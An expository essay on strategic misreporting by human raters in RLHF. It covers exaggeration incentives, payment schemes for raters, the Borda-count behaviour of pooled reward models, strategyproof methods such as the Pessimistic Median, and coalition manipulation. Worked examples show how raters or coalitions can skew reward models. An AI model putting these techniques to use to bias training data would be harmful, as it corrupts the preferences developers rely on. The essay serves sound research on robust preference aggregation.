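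Even a slight dislike of lying can undo the equilibrium in a large pool. Suppose a rater would pay $20 to move the model from one end of the scale to the other, and proportionally less for smaller shifts. If the rater's ideal is 0.5 and the result is below that, reporting 1 instead of 0.5 is worth $10/n to them in a pool of n raters. If lying feels as bad as losing one cent, it is worthwhile only in a pool of fewer than 1,000 raters. So although the distortion is the same at every n when raters don't mind lying, a fixed dislike of each lie, however small, makes raters who care only about their own use honest once the pool is large enough.

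The dislike of lying may not carry over from dice to ratings. Someone who misreports a die roll contradicts the number they saw, but a rater who marks an answer "much better" instead of "slightly better" contradicts no clear fact and may not think of this as lying. Abeler and colleagues conclude that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest. The wish to be seen as honest may have little effect on ratings, because an exaggerated opinion looks just like a strong one.

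### Raters who care about other users

The rater in the last example cared only about their own use of the model. Other raters may care how it answers everyone, especially on subjects such as religion or medical advice. For them, the stakes grow with the number of users.

We can compare the two using the same $20 figure and the same lie, which moves the result by 0.5/n. A second rater believes that every user would benefit just as much from the same shift, and values a dollar to a stranger at a tenth of a cent to themselves. These numbers are invented, but the comparison doesn't depend much on the exact values.

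| Raters | Users | Value of the lie, own use only | Value of the lie, counting all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 million | 1 cent | $1,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 million | 0.1 cent | $100 |
| 10,000 | 1 billion | 0.1 cent | $1,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 billion | 0.01 cent | $100 |

At every size, the lie is worth at least 100,000 times as much to the rater who cares about all users. If this rater cared a thousandth as much about strangers, the $100 would shrink to 10 cents, which still outweighs the one-cent dislike of lying. Hiring ten times as many raters cuts the lie's value to a tenth, but having ten times as many users restores it.

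Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan have used similar reasoning to explain why people vote in large elections. As an electorate grows, each voter has a smaller chance of deciding the result, but the result affects more people, so a voter who cares about others has roughly as much reason to vote as before. In AI training, the number of people affected can grow much faster than the number of raters, because a developer can add millions of users without hiring another rater.

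Caring a lot about other people's welfare doesn't always give a rater a reason to lie. A rater who wants users to get what they themselves prefer, and who thinks the other raters are typical users, should worry that exaggerating will move the model away from what most people want. Raters are most tempted to lie when they are confident that they know better than the other raters what is good for users. That confidence is probably rare on questions of tone and more common on moral or political questions.

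### Too little influence to read carefully

The smallness of one rater's influence reduces the gain from lying, but it also reduces the reward for doing the job well. Political scientists know this problem as the paradox of voting. In the standard model, which Meir and Ghalme (2026), in *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention*, trace to Anthony Downs in 1957, a person votes if

p · V + D ≥ G

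where p is the chance that the vote decides the election, V is the benefit of getting the preferred winner, D is the satisfaction of doing one's duty, and G is the cost of voting. Puppe and Rollmann cite an estimate that one vote had about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the 1992 US presidential election. Even if the right winner were worth $10,000 to a voter, p · V would be only a tenth of a cent. Yet Meir and Ghalme note that more than half of voters have typically turned out for these elections, so either duty matters a good deal or people misjudge p.

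For a rater, G is the effort of reading two long answers closely and checking their claims. If that takes five minutes of time worth $24 an hour, it costs $2. A rater who cares only about their own use has no reason to spend that much to influence a pool of 10,000. Unlike a bored voter, who can stay at home, a paid rater has to choose an answer, so the developer receives a worthless label that looks like any other.

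Carelessness can also help the raters who are trying to steer the model. Suppose 10,000 raters choose between blunt and polite answers. To influence training, 1,000 of them always pick blunt, while the other 9,000 prefer polite by 60 to 40. If everyone reads carefully, blunt gets 46% of the choices and loses. If 6,000 of the 9,000 choose at random instead, their choices split evenly and no longer offset those of the 1,000, so blunt gets 52% and wins.

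Users can abstain from pressing thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, so the voting model fits them more closely. Meir and Ghalme show that if people's perceived influence shrinks to zero as the population grows, eventually only those who find voting no burden take part. The option that more of these people support then wins, even if most of the population prefers the other. For example, if 60% of users like blunt answers and 40% like polite ones, but only 1% of the first group and 3% of the second ever press a button, polite answers get twice as many votes.

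The result changes if people believe their vote matters whenever opinion is evenly divided, however many others vote. Meir and Ghalme then find equilibria in which a substantial share of people vote and the election is nearly tied. In some of these equilibria the majority's favourite almost always wins when the population is large, while in others each side wins half the time.

Some evidence suggests that people overestimate their influence. In the vote on the bike workshop and the garden, Puppe and Rollmann compared voters' beliefs about their impact with their actual impact, and classed 81% of those voting under the average rule as overestimating it. A rater who makes the same mistake might read more carefully, but might also overestimate the benefit of lying.

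### Paying for effort without paying for lies

The chance to influence the model gives most raters little reason to work hard, so developers have to rely on pay. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies how a company could check and reward raters' effort. In its model, a rater reads a comparison carefully with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. The company can't observe η, and it can't mark labels right or wrong, because careful raters may disagree.

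One common way to check raters is to have an expert label some of the same comparisons. Liu and colleagues use four real datasets to calculate the smallest error that any such test could have. In three of them, people's preferences were often close to 50–50, so careful labels were hard to tell from random ones, and the company would need to check 100 to 500 labels per rater. If each rater produces 1,000 labels a week, that is so much checking that the company could reasonably hire the experts to do the rating instead. The choices in the fourth dataset were clearer, and the company would need far fewer checks.

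Paying for agreement with an expert can also punish honesty. If a careful rater would choose the polite answer with probability p and the expert would choose it with probability q, then in the model of Liu and colleagues they agree with probability

1/2 + 2η(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2)

When the rater and the expert judging them have opposite tastes, the last term is negative, so more careful work lowers the rater's score. If the rater picks the polite answer 80% of the time when reading carefully and the expert picks it 20% of the time, they agree on 32% of comparisons. The rater would agree with the expert on 50% by flipping a coin and on 80% by always picking the blunt answer.

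Paying raters for agreement with the majority creates the same problem, and a larger pool can make it worse. Suppose the company pays a 5-cent bonus for each label that matches the majority of five colleagues. A rater prefers the polite answer but thinks each colleague has a 70% chance of choosing the blunt one. An honest label earns the bonus 16% of the time and a dishonest one 84% of the time, so lying earns about 3.4 cents more per label on average. With 101 colleagues, the majority is almost certain to choose the blunt answer, and lying earns nearly the full 5 cents more. In the terms of Azevedo and Budish's theorem, the rater envies those who report preferring blunt answers, and adding raters doesn't remove that envy. If everyone with a minority taste does this, a pool that is split 70 to 30 will look unanimous.

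Liu and colleagues instead propose checking raters against themselves. The company shows a rater some comparisons twice and counts how often the two labels match. If a rater who always reads carefully matches 95% of the time, one who reads carefully 80% of the time will match 86%, and one who always guesses at random will match 50%. The check doesn't depend on anyone else's taste, so it doesn't penalise unusual opinions. On datasets with many close comparisons, it also needs fewer checked labels to judge effort than checking against an expert does.

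Self-consistency is a measure of effort and can't detect strategic misreporting. A rater who always picks the blunt answer to influence training gets a perfect score, as does one who always picks the shorter text without reading it. An honest rater with a mild preference may do badly. Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone who chooses a given blunt answer six times in ten, independently each time, will match their own earlier label only 52% of the time. A bonus for consistency would reward this rater for exaggerating, however many other raters there were. The problem should be smaller if most people remember their opinions and repeat them, as Liu and colleagues assume careful raters usually do.

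The form of payment also matters. Liu and colleagues compare a fixed bonus for passing a threshold with pay that rises in proportion to the measured score. Both leave the company worse off than if it could observe effort directly, but checking four times as many labels roughly halves this shortfall under the threshold bonus and cuts it to about a quarter under proportional pay. They prove that no other form of contract makes the shortfall shrink faster than proportional pay does if raters can choose any level of effort. Earlier work found that threshold bonuses were best when raters choose among a few fixed levels.

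Ideally, a payment scheme for ratings would reward both effort and honesty. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan model raters who decide how hard to work and whether to tell the truth. They propose a scheme based on agreement between peers and list three properties such a scheme should have, including one meant to rule out equilibria among uninformed raters, but they had not yet proved that their scheme has these properties.

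### Models that adapt to each user

Personalised models also give raters private outcomes. If a developer trains a separate model for each person using only that person's ratings, they have no other ratings to counteract, and exaggerating would only make the model blunter or more polite than they want.

Users again have an incentive to exaggerate if the developer mixes personal and shared ratings, which may be necessary when each person supplies only a few. Suppose each user's model is set halfway between their own report and the average of everyone's. If the average is 0.4, a user whose ideal is 0.7 gets a model at 0.55 by reporting honestly and at 0.7 by reporting 1. This gain of 0.15 is about the same whether the pool has a hundred people or a hundred million.

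Sorting users into groups can have a similar effect. A developer might put users who report less than 0.5 in one group and everyone else in another, then train one model for each group. If the two models end up at 0.2 and 0.6, a user whose ideal is 0.45 will prefer the second model and can get it by reporting 0.55. The user benefits by switching groups, without having to change either model, so the benefit doesn't depend on how many users there are.

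## What has been proved about strategic raters in RLHF

RLHF is more complicated than an average or an election, because it infers rewards from comparisons and then trains a model to score well on them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the usual way of pooling comparisons amounts to a voting rule that raters can manipulate. Kleine Buening and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) studied how much damage a strategic rater can do and how much performance is lost by removing the incentive to lie. They proved that the loss from removing it completely rises with the number of raters. This is compatible with the large-market theorems, in which the incentive fades as the number grows, although the two sets of results seem to conflict.

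### Pooled ratings work like a Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a single reward model fitted to everybody's ratings ranks answers in order of their Borda count. When raters compare answers, an answer's Borda count is the chance that a randomly chosen rater picks it over a randomly chosen alternative.

The result follows from how the fitting works. At the best fit, the average win rate that the reward model predicts for each answer A equals the one in the data, apart from a small correction that keeps the rewards finite:

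average over B of P(A over B) = average over B of 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side increases with r(A), so an answer that wins more often gets a higher reward. In the earlier example of five raters and four styles, each style wins as many comparisons as it has Borda points, so the same lie about polite answers gives blunt answers the higher reward.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn at random with equal probability, and a reward function that can give any answer any score. Real projects meet none of these conditions exactly. A neural network that learns to give one polite answer a high score also gives similar answers high scores, so both a dishonest rating and the honest ratings that offset it change the scores of answers that nobody rated.

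Siththaranjan and colleagues infer the incentive to misreport from existing results on the Borda count, but don't measure how much a rater could gain. Carroll's lower bound on the gain under this rule falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of voters, but grows with the number of options, and a chatbot has countless possible answers. But a rater who labels a few dozen pairs can't exploit most of those answers. An and Du conclude that developers should treat collecting ratings as a problem in mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for self-interested participants.

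The Borda count can also give honest raters reason to complain. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users say whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, US aid for low-income students. Most users are well off and would rather see something else, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. Suppose 80 of 100 users each lose 1 from seeing the information and the other 20 each gain 10. Showing it would bring a net benefit of 120, but users would prefer the alternative by 80 to 20.

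If users always pick the option they prefer, their choices show which one they like but not how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only such choices can always rank answers by their average benefit. A low-income student could try to make up for this limit by marking the answers that compete with grant information as worse than they are. The lie might even improve average welfare.

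### A model with linear rewards

Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that raters choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, so a rater's consistency reveals how strongly they prefer one answer to another, and raters can lie about that strength too. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' model, pooled RLHF is manipulable when labels carry information about intensity, and becomes strategyproof in the limit where every rater always picks the answer they prefer. This seems to differ from the Borda result because their model treats the outcome of each comparison as a separate average of votes, so a rater can't lie about one comparison to win another.

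Kleine Buening and colleagues describe each answer by d features, such as how blunt or polite it is. Each rater has a weight for every feature, and the rater's reward for an answer y to a prompt x is the weighted sum

r_i(x, y) = w_i1 φ_1(x, y) + … + w_id φ_d(x, y)

The developer knows the features φ but not the weights w, whose overall size has a known cap. Each of the n raters labels m comparisons that the developer fixed in advance, and a strategic rater labels them according to false weights. The developer records who gave each label, estimates each rater's weights, and tries to maximise welfare, the average of the raters' true utilities.

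Kleine Buening and colleagues examine two methods that other researchers designed for raters who disagree. Pessimistic Social Welfare chooses the model with the highest total reward across raters, using cautious estimates. MaxMin-RLHF chooses the model that does best for whichever rater likes it least. Neither method is strategyproof, even when the developer has enough labels for perfect estimates.

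### How many liars it takes

The proof for Pessimistic Social Welfare needs only two raters and two answers. Each answer has two features, which we can call bluntness and politeness. One rater cares only about bluntness, with weights (1, 0), and the other only about politeness, with weights (0, 1). Answer A is moderately blunt and polite, with features (1/2, 1/2). Answer B is blunter but not polite at all, with features (3/4, 0).

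| Report | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|
| Bluntness rater, honest: (1, 0) | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Politeness rater, honest: (0, 1) | 1/2 | 0 |
| **Total if both are honest** | **1** | **3/4** |
| Bluntness rater, lying: (1, −1) | 0 | 3/4 |
| **Total after the lie** | **1/2** | **3/4** |

If both raters are honest, the developer chooses A. If the bluntness rater pretends to dislike politeness, the developer chooses B. The liar's true utility rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and the other rater's falls from 1/2 to 0. The lie would be hard to spot in the labels, because an honest rater with these weights picks B over A about 56% of the time, and the liar does so about 68% of the time.

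The same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF if the other rater has weights (1/2, 1/2). With honest reports, the lower of the two raters' scores is 1/2 for A and 3/8 for B, so A wins. The lie cuts A's lower score to 0 and leaves B's at 3/8, so B wins.

Now put n raters in the first example, half of each type, and let c of the bluntness raters report (1, −M). The number M is how much they pretend to dislike politeness. Honest reports would give A a total of n/2 and B a total of 3n/8. Each liar takes M/2 off A's total and leaves B's unchanged, because B has no politeness to dislike. The developer therefore switches to B when

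n/2 − cM/2 < 3n/8, which means c > n/(4M)

| Raters | Liars needed, M = 1 | M = 10 | M = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26 | 3 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 251 | 26 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 2,501 | 251 | 26 |
| 100,000 | 25,001 | 2,501 | 251 |

With M = 1, a single liar gets their way in a pool of two, can only produce a tie in a pool of four, and changes nothing in a larger one. But if slightly more than a quarter of the pool tells the same lie, they succeed however large the pool is. If nothing limits M, even one rater among 10,000 can succeed by making M larger than 2,500.

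A limit on M therefore matters as much as the number of raters. Without one, a rater can fake a huge M by always picking the less polite answer. Capping the estimated weights prevents this.

A pooled reward model limits each rater in a different way. If everyone compares A with B equally often, honest raters in this example pick B 47% of the time overall. A liar can at most pick B every time, so it takes about 7% of the pool, or roughly 690 people out of 10,000, to push B above 50%. That is far fewer than the 2,501 liars needed with M = 1, but no single rater can change the result alone, however strong a preference they fake.

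### One rater against everyone else

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that one strategic rater can destroy almost all the welfare that Pessimistic Social Welfare would otherwise achieve. The rater does this by lying about a feature nobody cares about.

Suppose the cap on weights is 1 and there are 101 raters. A hundred of them care only about accuracy, each with a weight of 0.01. The last cares only about humour, with a weight of 1. Answer A is almost perfectly accurate and has no humour. Answer B isn't accurate at all, has a trace of humour worth 0.01, and is full of bullet points, which no one likes or dislikes. If everyone reports honestly, A's total is almost 1 and B's is 0.01.

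The humour rater now claims to care only about bullet points, with a weight of 1. This makes B's total very slightly higher than A's, so the developer chooses B. The raters' true utilities then add up to 0.01 instead of almost 1.

Kleine Buening and colleagues summarise this by saying that a single strategic rater can cause "arbitrarily large misalignment with social welfare". The result depends heavily on the other raters caring very little. In the general version of the proof, each of them has a weight of 1/(n − 1) times the cap, so together they count for as much as one rater at the cap, however many there are. If the hundred accuracy raters had weights of 0.02 instead of 0.01, they would outweigh the liar by two to one. When raters' weights don't shrink as the pool grows, a big enough pool will outweigh any single liar whose weights the developer has capped.

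The liar in this example gains only 0.01, so even a slight dislike of lying would probably stop them. But if they do lie, the others lose a hundred times that amount. A rule that limits how much a rater can gain by misreporting can still allow large losses for everyone else.

### The cost of exact strategyproofness

A developer could rule out all such lies with an exactly strategyproof method. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any such method with n raters loses at least (n − 1)/n of the achievable welfare under some preferences. That loss is half with two raters, 99% with 100 and 99.99% with 10,000.

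The proof turns an election into an RLHF problem with one prompt, where each candidate is an answer with its own feature. Raters value their favourite answer at 1, their second choice at just under 1, and everything else at almost nothing. A strategyproof training method would also be a strategyproof way to run the election, so by the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem it must either follow one fixed rater's preferences or choose between only two answers.

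A method that always chooses one rater's favourite answer does badly if nobody else likes it. Suppose this rater likes A best and B second, while 99 others like B best and A least. The method chooses A, which is worth a total of about 1 across all raters, although B would have been worth almost 100. A method that can only choose between two fixed answers does even worse if everyone prefers a third.

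Using a lottery doesn't help. Gibbard later showed that a strategyproof voting rule that uses chance must be a random mixture of rules that obey one voter and rules that choose between two outcomes. Suppose 100 raters each have a different favourite answer but share the same second choice. Training the model to the taste of one randomly drawn rater pleases that person and leaves the other 99 with almost nothing, while the second choice would have pleased everyone. Rules limited to two answers will rarely choose that shared second choice when there are many possible answers.

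These losses are worst cases, and the same methods can do well when raters agree. If 90 of 100 raters have the same favourite, picking a rater at random and using their favourite selects it 90% of the time. The worst case gets worse as the number of raters grows because the rules the theorem allows leave out almost all raters' preferences, and a larger pool means more raters are left out.

### Why the large-market results still hold

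The lower bound applies only to methods that allow no gain from misreporting under any set of reports, whereas strategyproofness in the large allows a small expected gain.

In a pool of 10,000 raters with the bluntness and politeness weights above and M capped at 1, one lie takes 1/2 off A's total, so it can change the result only if A's lead under honest reporting is at most 1/2. A leads by 1,250 when there are equal numbers of each type, but the totals are nearly equal when there are about twice as many bluntness raters as politeness raters, and a liar may then be able to gain 1/4. Choosing the highest total is therefore not strategyproof.

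But if the raters' types are independent draws, even a rater who expects exactly this two-to-one split has less than a 1% chance of being able to change the result, and the expected gain is below 0.0025. This rule loses no welfare when raters are honest. To remove the remaining gain in every case, the developer would have to switch to a method that can lose 99.99% of the welfare.

Although each rater can expect to gain only a little by misreporting, the result can still be bad if everyone does it. Suppose 55% of raters care only about bluntness, the rest care only about politeness, and everyone may report any weights from −M to M. Honest reports lead to A. But a rater who prefers B can't do better than to report (M, −M), and one who prefers A can't do better than to report (−M, M). If they all do this, the developer chooses B, which the larger group prefers. Average welfare falls from 0.50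 to 0.41 regardless of the number of raters, just as the combined effect of exaggerated averages doesn't depend on the pool's size.

### The Pessimistic Median

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof and doesn't have to sacrifice so much welfare. They call it the Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a rater's labels most probable. The method has four steps:

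1. Estimate each rater's weights from that rater's own labels.
2. Draw a region around each estimate that very probably contains the rater's true weights. With more labels per rater, the regions are smaller.
3. Pick one set of weights from each region and take the median for each feature separately. Do this for every possible combination of picks, and keep all the resulting medians.
4. Score each possible model by its reward under the least favourable of these medians, and choose the model with the highest score.

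Medians are less sensitive to exaggeration than averages. Suppose five raters give politeness weights of −0.5, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. The average is 0.32 and the median is 0.4. If the rater at −0.5 reports −100 instead, the average falls to about −20, but the median stays at 0.4.

This protection relies on Kleine Buening and colleagues' assumption that a developer can set every feature independently, anywhere between its minimum and maximum. The best model is then as polite as possible if the median weight on politeness is positive, and as impolite as possible if it is negative. Only the sign of the median matters, so with an odd number of raters and perfect estimates, the method amounts to a separate majority vote on each feature. A rater who likes politeness can't do better than to report a positive weight, because making that weight larger won't turn a negative median positive.

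The assumption also explains how the method avoids the lower bound. In the election proof, every answer has its own feature, and a model can't give all the answers at once. Raters can rank those answers in any order, as the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem requires. If features are independent, raters disagree only about whether to increase or decrease each one.

Many real features aren't independent. An answer can't be both as short and as thorough as possible. In the two-answer example, B is blunter than A but less polite, so a developer choosing between them can't treat the features separately. Suppose three raters have weights for bluntness and politeness of (1, 0.4), (0.6, 1) and (0.6, 0). The medians are 0.6 and 0.4, so A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.45. The first rater prefers B and can make it win by reporting 0.1 for politeness, which lowers A's score to 0.35. A rater can therefore manipulate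 the median here even though the developer's estimates are perfect.

When features are independent, the remaining incentive to lie comes from errors in the estimates. A rater who likes politeness only slightly may, by chance, produce labels that suggest a dislike of it. The pessimistic scoring can also treat a weak preference as if it pointed the other way. Exaggerating makes both mistakes less likely. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that such exaggeration is harmless because it strengthens a preference in its true direction. They prove the same upper bound on lost welfare for raters who exaggerate this way as for honest raters.

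### More raters or more labels from each

The main theorem about the Pessimistic Median limits the gain from misreporting. With probability at least 1 − δ, rater i's gain is at most

constant × κ_i × √((d + log(n/δ)) / m)

The upper limit on a rater's gain from strategic manipulation halves when each rater supplies four times as many labels. Adding raters raises the limit slightly, since the number of raters appears only inside a logarithm.

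The factor κ_i measures how well rater i's comparisons cover the behaviour of every model that could result. If a rater has never compared two answers that differ in politeness, their labels don't show how much they value it, and the theorem gives no useful limit. The developer controls this factor by choosing the comparisons, and the rater can't affect it by lying. The comparisons must cover more than the best model, because a liar might push the developer towards a very different one. A weaker guarantee, that honesty is approximately the best choice when everyone else is honest, only requires the comparisons to cover the model that would result if all raters were honest.

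The constant can be large because it includes a factor that grows exponentially with the largest possible reward. This factor is about 5 when the largest reward is 1 and about 150 when it is 5. It grows because raters with very strong preferences almost always choose the same way, so it is hard to tell from their labels exactly how strong those preferences are.

By this measure, some of the smallest pools look best. If raters shared the work equally, the 3,603 people who labelled the Community Alignment dataset each compared about 65 pairs of answers, and the 115 who labelled Anthropic's HH each compared about 1,470. With ten features, and ignoring all the other factors, √(d/m) is 0.39 for Community Alignment and 0.08 for HH. But reward models built on language models typically use thousands of features to represent an answer, and with 4,000 features √(d/m) exceeds 1 even for HH.

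If a developer has a fixed budget of N labels, using more raters means getting fewer labels from each. Since m = N/n, the limit on the gain becomes proportional to √(dn/N). It therefore grows as the square root of the number of raters, so using 100 times as many raters raises the limit tenfold.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also limit how much welfare the method loses compared with the best possible model. Leaving out constants, logarithms and coverage, this limit is

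√(d/n) + n√(d/m)

The term √(d/n) covers the difference between the median rater and the average rater, and falls as raters join. The term n√(d/m) covers errors in estimating everyone's weights, and grows as raters join, even if each new rater supplies as many labels as the others. With a million labels and ten features, the figures are:

| Raters | Labels each | Limit on gain, √(d/m) | Median versus average, √(d/n) | Estimation errors, n√(d/m) |
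|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 3,200 |

The sum of the two welfare terms is smallest with about 18 raters, but that isn't a good reason to hire only 18. Both terms are upper bounds, and a bound that grows with n doesn't show that the true loss or the true gain grows. A limit of 3,200 is uninformative if rewards range from −1 to 1. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe the method as converging to the best model as raters and labels increase, but this bound guarantees that only if the number of labels per rater grows faster than n².

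The factor of n in the estimation term is probably an artefact of the proof. Kleine Buening and colleagues compare the true median with the estimated one by replacing the raters' true weights with estimates one person at a time and adding up n possible errors. But if every estimate of the weight on politeness is within 0.1 of the truth, the estimated median is also within 0.1 of the true median, however many raters there are. The bound also implies that a thousand raters with identical tastes could do much worse than one of them alone, which seems implausible. A better proof may remove the factor, but some dependence on m will remain, because Kleine Buening and colleagues note that no method in their setting can guarantee a welfare loss smaller than the order of √(d/m).

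The term √(d/n), by contrast, may be too optimistic. In the March 2025 version of the paper, it rests on a lemma that the median of raters' weights approaches their average as n grows. This is true if the weights are spread symmetrically around the average, but can fail if they are skewed. In the Pell Grant example, 80% of users would put a weight of −1 on grant information and 20% a weight of 10. The average is 1.2, but the median is −1 in any large pool, so the method would leave the information out, as pooled RLHF does. The median is hard to manipulate because it doesn't depend on how strongly people feel, but this also means the method can leave out something that matters a great deal to a minority.

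The limit on the gain from misreporting is also a worst-case bound. It has to hold even when the other raters are so evenly split on a feature that one person's report decides it. If raters hold independent views, such ties become rarer as the pool grows, so the expected gain under the Pessimistic Median probably falls, although this theorem doesn't prove it.

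## When raters coordinate

The theorems about large pools assume that raters report independently. A coalition (a group of raters who coordinate their reports) breaks that assumption. Its members push in the same direction, so their effects add up.

A coalition of a fixed size still has less influence in a larger pool. But the coalition needed to change a close result grows much more slowly than the pool.

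### The square-root law

Suppose 10,000 raters vote for blunt or polite answers, and each is equally likely to choose either. Random variation typically gives one side a lead of about √10,000, or 100 votes. Now add 100 raters who like chatty answers best, then blunt, then polite, and suppose chatty answers have no chance of winning. If all 100 vote for blunt answers instead, they change the result whenever polite would have won by fewer than 100 votes, which happens about 34% of the time. One such rater acting alone could change the result about 0.4% of the time.

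In a pool of a million raters, the typical lead is about 1,000 votes, so a coalition needs about 1,000 members to have the same chance. That is ten times as many people, but only 0.1% of the pool instead of 1%.

The square root also matters for averages. Suppose honest scores on a scale from −3 to 3 have a standard deviation of 1.5. The average then varies by about 1.5/√n depending on which raters the developer hires. If c raters each exaggerate by 2, they shift the average by 2c/n. These amounts are equal when c is 0.75√n, or 75 people in a pool of 10,000. A much smaller coalition shifts the average less than chance differences in who is hired.

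In *On the average minimum size of a manipulating coalition*, Pritchard and Slinko calculate how many voters must coordinate to change an election when every ranking of the options is equally likely. With three options, the smallest successful coalition averages about 0.49√n voters under plurality and 0.85√n under the Borda count, or 49 and 85 people among 10,000 voters. With five options, these figures fall to about 30 and 35 because the two leading options tend to be closer together. The Borda count resists manipulation better here than in Carroll's comparison, which looked for the beliefs that most favour a manipulator instead of averaging over random votes.

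*Average-Case Tractability of Manipulation in Voting via the Fraction of Manipulators* (Procaccia and Rosenschein, 2007) studies how a coalition's size affects its power under rules that give points for each position on the ballot. With n voters, the gap between two options' scores varies by order √n. A coalition of c voters can close a gap of order c, so the chance that it can change the winner is at most of order c/√n. As the electorate grows, a coalition that grows more slowly than √n can almost never change the winner, while one that grows faster can almost always choose the winner from among the options that are equally popular on average.

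Xia and Conitzer (2008), in *Generalized scoring rules and the frequency of coalitional manipulability*, extend the law to a class of voting rules that includes every commonly studied rule they know of. They prove that a coalition of about n^p members among n voters, with p below 1/2, succeeds with probability at most of order n^(p − 1/2). This bound can fall slowly as n grows. For a coalition of n^0.4 members, ignoring constants, it is 40% among 10,000 voters (40 members) and 25% among a million (251 members).

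Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz (2013), in *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power*, prove that as a coalition grows from a small multiple of √n to a large one, its chance of being able to change the result rises smoothly from near 0 to near 1, with no sharp threshold at √n. They assume that every option has a reasonable chance of winning. Their formula for a coalition large enough to elect any option it likes is very cautious. With three options and random votes, the formula requires about 386√n members to guarantee a 90% chance, which is more than the whole electorate unless there are at least 149,000 voters.

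Simulations suggest that much smaller coalitions are enough. In Walsh's (2010) *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting*, coalitions voted as a block for a randomly chosen candidate, and those of about √n succeeded roughly half the time. Walsh was testing whether a successful manipulation would be too hard for a computer to find, as it can be in the worst case under this voting rule. The calculation was easy in almost all of the simulated elections, and the hardest cases were those in which the coalition was too small to have much chance anyway.

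Xia (2023), in *The Impact of a Coalition*, gives the most precise general result. For many common rules, the likelihood that some coalition of at most c voters can gain by misreporting is of order

min(c/√n, 1)

Each additional member raises a coalition's chance of changing the result by an amount of order 1/√n, or roughly one percentage point among 10,000 voters, until the coalition reaches about √n members. Making the least popular option win is harder. With three options, under most rules that give points by position, the chance that a coalition of c members can do so is of order (c/√n)². For a coalition of 10 among 10,000 voters, that is about 1% instead of 10%, and each new member adds more than the one before.

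Xia also considers an adversary who can first alter a fixed share of the votes. The worst-case likelihood of manipulation then no longer falls as the electorate grows, however small that share is. One per cent of 10,000 votes is 100, about the number needed under the square-root law, but one per cent of a million votes is 10,000, ten times the number needed.

### When one side is clearly ahead

The square-root law depends on close results. If 10,000 raters prefer polite to blunt by 52% to 48%, polite leads by 400 votes. Each vote that changes from polite to blunt reduces the lead by 2, so it takes about 200 changed votes, or 2% of the total, to overturn the result. If a million raters split the same way, it takes about 20,000, which is also 2%.

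Procaccia and Rosenschein prove a general version of this. If one option is the clear favourite, a coalition almost never stops it from winning as long as the coalition's share of the electorate shrinks towards zero, even if the coalition is much larger than √n.

The table shows the chance that the raters discussed earlier, who prefer chatty answers but vote for blunt ones, change the result when there are 10,000 other raters. Each adds a vote to one side without taking one from the other, so each reduces the lead by only 1.

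| Coalition | Others evenly split | Known 52–48 lean to polite | Polite anywhere from 45% to 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4% | 0.002% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 34% | 0.1% | 5% |
| 200 | 48% | 2% | 10% |
| 500 | 50% | 84% | 25% |

The first column of percentages stops at 50% because blunt would have won half the time without any help. The last column is probably the most realistic for a coalition that knows little about the other raters. In that column, the chance of changing the result depends on the coalition's share of the pool. A coalition of 1% of the raters has about a 5% chance, whether the pool has 10,000 people or a million.

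In *How the Size of a Coalition Affects Its Chances*, Slinko proves a similar result for elections with any number of options. If every possible tally is equally likely, the chance that c voters can change the result is at most a constant times c/n. Voters in this model are more alike than in the model with random rankings, so close elections are rarer. Slinko also cites results showing that, with three options, like-minded coalitions of unlimited size could manipulate about 29% of tallies under plurality and about half under the Borda count. For the remaining tallies, no group that would benefit from a different winner can get that winner elected by misreporting.

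Raters are unlikely to be evenly split on most questions. If 70% of them prefer polite answers, a coalition would have to change a fifth of all votes to overturn that majority. But training data covers many questions, and a coalition that would accept any of several changes to the model can probably find some questions on which raters are closely divided.

### How coalitions form

Raters who would benefit from a coalition may still not join it. Suppose each of the 100 raters who prefer chatty answers values a blunt model at $20 more than a polite one. By voting together, they gain about $680 in total, on average. If taking part costs each rater $1, counting their time and the risk of losing their job, the coalition is well worth forming. But the hundredth member raises the chance of success by only about 0.24 percentage points, which is worth about 5 cents to that person, so each would rather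 leave the work to the others. This problem should be smaller among raters who care how the model treats all its users, because they have much more at stake.

Raters who lie together can also misjudge the effect and end up with a worse result. Pritchard and Slinko give an example with six voters and a Borda count, retold here with styles of answer as the options. Polite starts with 7 points, blunt with 6 and chatty with 5. Two raters prefer blunt, then polite, then chatty. To help blunt win, both rank polite last and chatty second. Polite drops to 5 points, but chatty rises to 7 and wins, which is the result both raters like least.

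Under some rules, raters don't need to plan together. When a developer averages scores, like-minded raters who each exaggerate can act as a coalition without meeting. Planning matters more when a lone liar achieves nothing, as in the earlier example of linear rewards, where slightly more than a quarter of the pool had to tell the same lie.

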